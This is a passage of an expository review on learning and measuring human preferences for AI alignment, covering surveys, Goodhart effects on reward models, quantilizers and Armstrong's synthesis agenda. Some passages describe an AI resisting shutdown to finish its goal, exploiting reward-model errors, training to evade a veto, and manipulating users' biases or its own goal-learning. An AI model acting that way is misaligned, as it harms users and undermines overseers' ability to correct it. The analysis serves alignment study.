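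Indeterminacy would matter much less if nearly every sensible way of reflecting led to the same answer. Researchers can test this on a small scale by giving people the same arguments in different orders and checking whether they reach the same conclusion. Even perfect agreement would show this only for the arguments the researchers thought to include.

Several philosophers ask why anyone should idealise preferences. We check a watch's battery because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a weak battery would not matter. Similarly, if something is good for Ana because she wants it, it is unclear why her actual wants should count for less than the ones she would have after reflection. One answer is that Ana already prefers that an assistant not act on her mistakes, and researchers can ask people about this preference.

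### Asking people about reflection

Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022), in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, surveyed Americans about ways of settling moral disagreements. The first survey had about 1,000 participants, recruited online and not nationally representative. It covered seven methods, including democracy, debates between well-intentioned experts, and thinking for a long time. On average, participants agreed that each would produce good policies.

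Respondents also expected each method to bring society closer to their own current views. They can't all have been right, since about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion was immoral and about 45% strongly disagreed. They didn't expect reflection to change their own minds much either, and more than 80% thought they were unlikely to change a moral belief in the next ten years.

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tested whether people approved of the methods only because they expected the results to support their own views. They asked participants to imagine a society of very intelligent, well-informed and well-meaning people in which a method had led to the opposite of the participant's own view on abortion. Average approval fell but stayed positive for every method except asking friends and family. This is encouraging, but people tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes, and participants gave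 up nothing by accepting an unwelcome result in an imaginary society.

In the follow-up survey, approval fell when the decision-makers' political or moral views differed from the participant's. It was also much lower when the wise and benevolent decision-makers were AI systems instead of people.

A third survey, published in March 2023, asked 1,000 Americans directly about AI. The researchers described a highly capable AI system working as a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot employee, and offered five ways to choose its instructions. *Aligned with who* ranks them from most to least popular:

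1. The AI considers many possible outcomes and does what it believes is best for society.
2. The AI asks a wide range of people what they prefer, or does what it believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think. (These two were about equally popular.)
3. The AI follows its users' values.
4. The AI follows whatever instructions its maker wants.

The researchers took this as a sign that people may be open to letting a reflection procedure guide an AI system. The low rating for company control is clear enough, but the support for idealised preferences is weaker. The option closest to idealised preferences, what users would do after long thought, was no more popular than asking people what they prefer now. The most popular option lets the AI judge what is "best" for society, a word each participant could interpret differently.

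The winning option is also hard to reconcile with people's distrust of AI decision-makers in the follow-up survey. *Aligned with who* suggests that the follow-up's description of a society run entirely by AIs may have put people off, or that the difference may be noise. People may also react differently to an AI "following instructions" than to an AI "making decisions", even where the AI would do the same thing. These surveys measured people's present opinions of reflection procedures and provide no evidence of what anyone would want after going through one.

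### What remains to be measured

Measuring preferences is useful only if what is good depends at least partly on what people want or would accept. Almost everyone believes it does for some decisions. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong no matter how many people enjoy it can still agree that whether Ana should live by the sea depends largely on what she wants.

Indeterminacy limits measurement in a different way. If equally good ways of reflecting lead to different answers, researchers can discover this, but collecting more data will not settle which answer to use. Somebody has to choose, and a survey about the choice would only add people's present opinions.

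The other objections change what researchers need to measure.

| Proposed target | What researchers would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Moral views that survive criticism | What well-informed people still accept after hearing the best objections |
| Explicit axioms | Which axioms people endorse after seeing reasons to break them, and how they apply them to cases |
| Standards for a role | Which standards the people affected accept, how they interpret them, and what each user wants |
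| Idealised preferences | How answers change with information and reflection, and whether different routes lead to the same answer |

Ordinary preference data contain little evidence about whether people would stand by a rule after hearing the best case against it. Collecting that evidence takes much longer than the minute an annotator needs to say which of two answers she prefers.

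## What an imperfect model of preferences can be used for

Suppose an assistant searches 1,000 job listings for Ana and scores each job by its predicted value to her. Each score is the true value plus a random error. True values and errors follow bell curves with the same spread, so half the variation in scores is noise.

With perfect scores, the top job would on average be 3.2 standard deviations better for Ana than a typical one. With noisy scores, the assistant can expect only half of a high score to be real, so the job it picks has an average true value of

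0.5 × (3.24 × √2) ≈ 2.3

Ana loses less than a third of the benefit to noise. The benefit is proportional to the square root of the measure's reliability, so a measure with a reliability of 0.25, like the typical lottery task, would still give her half the full benefit, or 1.6 standard deviations.

The winning job scores about 4.6, twice its true value, because the assistant picked it partly for a lucky error in its score. Ana should expect the job to be worse than forecast but still much better than a random one. Searching a million listings would raise the winner's true value to about 3.4. On these assumptions, a rough model is useful, and searching harder with it helps. But the calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to how good the job is.

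### When searching harder stops helping

On a bell curve, very large errors are almost impossible. Some quantities, such as financial returns, have "heavy tails", which means that extreme values are rare but much more common than a bell curve predicts. Suppose errors are like this, and the chance of an error larger than x is 1 in x³ (for x above 1). Then one listing in 8,000 has an error above 20, but only one in a billion has a true value above 6, so a score above 20 is almost certainly due to a huge error. The average true value of jobs that score above 20 is about 0.15. For jobs that score above 100, it is about 0.03, so Ana would do about as well by picking a listing at random.

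*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this happens whenever the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, choosing ever higher scores instead increases true value without limit.

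Developers who use RLHF usually try to contain errors by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This may fail when errors have heavy tails. With the errors described above, the original model would produce an answer with an error over 10,000 once in a trillion attempts. A new model that did so once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaved as before, would raise its average reward by at least 10, though its divergence from the original would be only about 0.02.

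Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two public reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 chatbot answers, and also searched for unusually high-scoring text. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and the search found nothing with a very high reward. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it could have missed text with a very high reward.

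Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on the true values. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the assistant scores very good and very bad jobs perfectly and makes errors only on ordinary jobs, whose true values are within one standard deviation of the average (between -1 and 1). These errors follow a bell curve and average zero. If they are twice as spread out as the true values, a score of 6 nearly always belongs to an ordinary job with a large positive error, because jobs truly worth 6 are much rarer. However high a score the assistant demands, the job it finds will almost never be worth more than 1.

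Real reward models probably fail because their errors are dependent in some way. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that training too hard against a reward model makes the answers worse, which should not have happened if the errors had been light-tailed and independent.

### What the model leaves out

A model of preferences can omit something people care about, as well as contain random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100 because attention and screen space are limited. The designers tell the system only about revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

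| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

With these illustrative starting values, pursuing the incomplete goal at first produces the results the designers hoped for. If they had judged the goal by those early results, they would have kept pursuing it past the point where the results were best.

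In this example no quantity can fall below zero, which limits the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, without that limit, the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Any big enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall far enough. The result holds for every incomplete goal. The proof also assumes that everything people value competes for the same resources and that the system never stops optimising. An assistant that only chooses between two job offers is far from meeting those conditions, but a system that runs a large part of the economy might meet them.

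They also propose two remedies. If the system can hold every omitted quantity constant, any gain on the stated goal is a real gain, but it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. The other remedy is for people to keep revising the goal so that it always covers whatever matters most to them at the moment, relative to the resources it takes. This requires much less data than a complete utility function. Before each small step, Ana would only have to know which things she cares about most and how to trade them off.

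Revising the goal works only if the system moves slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with their ability to change the goal. The system must also give up something the goal leaves out only when doing so yields more of what the goal includes. Without that last assumption, the system could destroy something valuable for almost no gain, and the strategy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately.

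Ordinary testing may not reveal a bad reward model in time. Suppose a developer tests one on typical answers, scored from 0 to 1, and finds an average error of 0.001. The model could misscore an unusual kind of answer by a full point, and if that kind made up one in 100,000 of the test answers, it would add only 0.00001 to the average. If the chatbot then learns in training to give this kind of answer every time, the average error rises from 0.001 to 1. A low test error guarantees good results only if it is small compared with the frequency of the rarest answer the system could choose, and most possible answers never appear in any test.

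*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, examines a related failure that can occur when a learned reward model is reused to train a new system from scratch. Earlier work mostly tested the performance of systems trained alongside their reward models. A new system may try things that the old one never did, and nobody has checked the reward model's scores for those.

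Experiments can partly answer how far to optimise an imperfect goal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of simulated environments, optimising an imperfect reward often helps up to a critical point and does harm beyond it. It derives a rule for stopping before that point. To use a rule like this, a developer needs some information about how wrong the reward could be, which they cannot get from the reward alone.

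### Aiming for adequate

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, but Armstrong still thinks a usable utility function is possible. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he argues that researchers have wanted something too elegant. Theories that cover everything, such as maximising pleasure, ignore most of what people value, while careful studies of trolley problems cover a tiny part of it. He would settle for a utility function that is complete but only "adequate". It must not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and each of her strong values must strongly influence it unless her other values firmly oppose that value.

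His example is someone who likes bacon and also wants to stay slim. The system gives each value a weight and adds them up. Suppose bacon has a weight of 60 and slimness 40, and that each has diminishing returns, so that having bacon at a share x of breakfasts is worth

60 × √x + 40 × √(1 − x)

The best compromise is bacon at about 69% of breakfasts. If she also thinks, with a weight of 20, that she shouldn't worry about her figure, the weight on slimness drops to 20 and the share of bacon rises to 90%. If that view has a weight of 50, the weight on slimness drops to zero but doesn't become negative, because not wanting to care about being slim is different from wanting to be fat.

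Questions she has never considered are harder to deal with. She might oppose liposuction if she first heard it described as a way for lazy people to cheat, but accept it if she first heard it described as something efficient people do. Armstrong proposes averaging over the opinions she might form without undue influence, but he admits he has not yet defined undue influence. Averaging also fails when the weight she gives to something will end up at either 0 or 10, because the system will use 5 and be wrong in both cases. If she would also like the system to agree with her, it has an incentive to manipulate her until her weight is 5.

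Armstrong developed this into a research agenda in 2019. It has roughly five steps.

1. **Find partial preferences.** These are the comparisons a person makes in her own mental picture of a situation, such as preferring to see a film with a friend instead of alone. If she isn't thinking about a subject, the system can ask a brief hypothetical question, because a long one might create the preference it is meant to find.
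2. **Extend them to new situations.** A fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
3. **Weigh them and add them up.** Answers about extreme situations count for less. Preferences about what kind of person to be combine in a different way, so that none of them is sacrificed completely.
4. **Apply her preferences about her preferences.** If she wishes she cared less about status, status gets less weight.
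5. **Check the result for disasters.** Some fears about the whole process are hard to express as one more preference to be added up.

In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong called finding the partial preferences the most important part of the synthesis, because it determines what there is to combine. Treating these mental comparisons as a person's preferences is a normative assumption, but it gives researchers something to look for besides behaviour.

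Armstrong also said that contradictory, changeable and manipulable values are relatively easy to handle, and that the hard case is values that don't yet exist. For example, when an elected leader starts to behave like a dictator, people may not know whether this is tyranny, which they should resist, or ordinary politics, which they should sit out until the next election, because they have never compared the options in that exact situation. He therefore advises against futures so strange that our moral categories break down, because he thinks a very bad result is more likely there than a very good one.

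Critics found the step from partial to general preferences especially doubtful. Someone who values happy conscious experiences can't use that value to rank every possible universe unless she knows which physical systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve such problems. Another critic thought the agenda relied too much on hand-designed parts. In image recognition, large models with a lot of data and computing power eventually outperformed hand-designed features. The same might happen here, but a model trained only to predict people won't necessarily represent their values in a form that anyone can extract. The same critic distrusted the fourth step, because some of what people say about how to reason about their values would be disastrous if a machine acted on it.

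Armstrong defends a rough approximation mainly by arguing that it would still rule out most disasters. For example, a system might consider ending all human contact because relationships can be painful. It is obvious that people would hate to be completely alone, so a very capable system could recognize this too. But recognizing it would help only if the system were already trying to do what the full synthesis recommends. If developers compute a flawed utility function first and then give it to the system, the system could understand that people would hate the result and pursue it anyway.

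The agenda is still a sketch. Armstrong applied it to a simple imaginary agent in *Full toy model for preference learning* and concluded that there may be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. There is no evidence yet from real people that different reasonable versions of the procedure produce similar utility functions.

### Helping with smaller goals

Much of the difficulty comes from wanting one set of preferences to cover everything. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* distinguishes two possible meanings of "learning what I want." An ambitious system learns what someone wants in the very long term. If she died tomorrow, it could continue to pursue her goals, perhaps by means she would never have thought of. A narrow system learns the smaller goals she is pursuing now, such as making an appointment.

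*What is narrow value learning?* defines narrow value learning as getting a system to behave as people want within a limited domain, without expecting it to cope with new situations. The simplest method is to imitate what people do.

A narrow system needs the kind of data that researchers can collect most easily, because people's answers are most stable on their own habits and on things they already care about. The system can also learn from its mistakes, because Ana will notice if her appointment is at the wrong time. An ambitious system needs her views on outcomes that nobody has lived through, where a mistake may be irreversible. Knowledge of psychology can make the narrow task even easier. Sarma and colleagues argued that a system with a better starting model needs fewer examples, as with the robot that learned more quickly not to cook the family dog.

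Christiano suggests that narrow systems might be enough even for large projects, because people with good assistants could form and carry out sophisticated plans of their own. *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* concludes that effective narrow learning would make advanced AI significantly easier to control. However, a system with a narrow goal can still have large effects. A system that tries to maximise the chance that Ana gets her appointment still has an incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off before the appointment is made. Narrow learning reduces how much a system has to know about her, but developers must separately limit what it does with that knowledge.

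### Designs that tolerate error

A system can make better use of a rough model if it keeps track of how rough each part is. Suppose one job scores 5 with an error variance of 4, and another scores 3 with an error variance of 0.2. If true values have a variance of 1, the best estimate of each job's value is its score divided by one plus its error variance:

5 / (1 + 4) = 1.0 and 3 / (1 + 0.2) = 2.5

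The assistant should recommend the second job. To do this, it needs a measure of how reliable each score is. Repeated questions would help provide one, but most preference datasets don't include them.

When the estimates are too uncertain, the assistant can ask the person. Suppose it is 70% sure that Ana prefers contract A to contract B. If her answers are right 80% of the time, it should do what she says, and it will be right 80% of the time instead of 70%. If her answers are right only 65% of the time, it should still guess A even if she says B, so asking doesn't help. The assistant needs to know how reliable both its guesses and her answers are. If it is wrongly 99% sure, it won't ask. Asking also can't correct an error that Ana shares, such as a false belief about what contract A involves.

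When there is no time to ask, or nobody knows the answer, the system can choose the option whose worst result is least bad across the reward functions it considers possible. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a training method of this type. The list of possible reward functions has to include the true one, but if the list is too long, almost every action looks terrible under at least one function and the system can do very little.

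Another approach is to limit how hard the system searches. A design called a quantilizer starts from a range of actions known to be fairly safe, such as those a sensible person might take. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top few per cent. If it picks from the top 1%, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was originally. The following example applies this to the job search, assuming bell-curve errors as large as the differences between jobs.

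| The assistant picks at random from | Average true value of the job | Chance of any particular disaster rises by at most |
|---|---|---|
| All listings | 0 | no increase |
| The top 10% | 1.2 | 10 times |
| The top 1% | 1.9 | 100 times |
| The top 0.1% | 2.4 | 1,000 times |

Most of the benefit comes from mild selection, while the possible harm keeps growing in proportion to the strength of selection. This limit on harm holds however the errors are distributed. A penalty on divergence doesn't provide such a limit. In the earlier example, the penalty barely rose when the chance of a wildly overrated answer increased a billionfold. But the quantilizer depends on the range of actions it starts with. If one sensible-looking action in 1,000 is disastrous, picking from the top 0.1% could make disaster certain. The quantilizer also can't find a brilliant action that no sensible person would consider.

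Developers can also use preference data as a test or a veto. If 60% of people prefer the new version of a chatbot and 30% of answers are random, the new version will get about 57% of the votes. With 1,000 independent voters, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the developer can tell that most people prefer the new version without knowing what any particular person wants.

A veto only has to separate acceptable options from unacceptable ones. Suppose one job listing in 100 is a scam, and a check catches 90% of scams while wrongly rejecting 10% of honest listings. About one in 900 of the listings that pass is a scam. The check does less well if the assistant has already selected the highest-scoring listings, because scams promise a lot and so tend to score high. If half of the top-scoring listings are scams, one in ten of those that pass will be a scam.

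People are well suited to drawing such lines when the case is clear, as it was in the most lopsided choices between kidney patients. But a veto loses its value if developers train the system to pass it, since the system may learn to produce whatever the veto misses. The veto's errors also need to differ from those in the scores. If the same annotators supply both, an answer that misleads them when they score it will probably also get past their veto.

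### Knowing someone's weaknesses

A model of how people choose can also help someone exploit them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) warns that a system may learn people's biases before it has any commitment to their values. For example, someone who knows that Ana gives in to cravings for cake at 11 pm could help her resist them or send her a cake advertisement at 10:55.

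Their evidence comes from a simulated video service. Each day the system picks one of 1,000 videos for a user, with the goal of getting her to finish it. Each video has five features that appeal to her preferences, such as its genre, and five that exploit her irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. She is more likely to finish a video that closely matches her on both, but only the match with her preferences benefits her. Watching a video that matches her preferences poorly is worse for her than doing something else.

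| System | How often the user finishes the video | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows both and maximises viewing | about 77% | about −2.4 |
| Knows both and picks what she would most enjoy | about 46% | about +3 |

A system that started with only people's preferences was as good at keeping them watching as one that started with only their irrationalities, but it did less harm. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of their values, and that AI systems should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and working out values from behaviour.

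The simulation supports only part of this. Gorman and Armstrong assumed from the start that exploiting an irrationality never benefits users, so a system that knows only irrationalities unsurprisingly serves them worst. They also expected that a system that knows only preferences would have to offer people a decent deal, but in the simulation it left users worse off than if they had not watched. Its advantage faded as it learned the rest from what users watched. The goal mattered far more than the information, since the two systems in the table knew the same things but had different goals.

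Their advice would also be difficult to follow for long. Inferring what people want from what they do requires some account of their mistakes, and a system that knows what Ana wants and watches what she does can often work out her mistakes anyway. Learning values first might still delay the danger, which could be worthwhile while developers are correcting a system's goals. Gorman and Armstrong cite research showing that a system can have an incentive to manipulate the learning of its goals if it acts on them while still learning them. Such a system would be more dangerous if it already knew which questions and wordings change people's answers, and much of the research on preference measurement consists of finding that out.

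### How much precision each use needs

The same data can therefore be good enough for one purpose and dangerous for another.

| Use | What the data must supply | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two versions of a product | Many independent answers | A bias most people share |
| Vetoing bad options | Reliable judgments of clear cases, kept out of training | Harm that looks harmless |
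| Helping with a familiar task | Preferences within that task, and a way to correct mistakes | Side effects outside the task |
| Picking from the top few per cent | Scores that are right more often than not, and a safe range of actions | A starting range with hidden dangers |
| Acting when sure and asking when unsure | Accurate estimates of how reliable the scores and the answers are | Overconfidence |
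| Finding the best of all possible actions | Scores that are accurate even for the strangest options and omit nothing important | One large error or one missing value |

The survey of life stories shows how much these standards differ. Despite the noise in individual answers, a health service could reasonably use the average trade-off between income and a longer life to compare two policies. But an assistant could not use that average to decide how Ana should live, because the average is weak evidence of what she wants.
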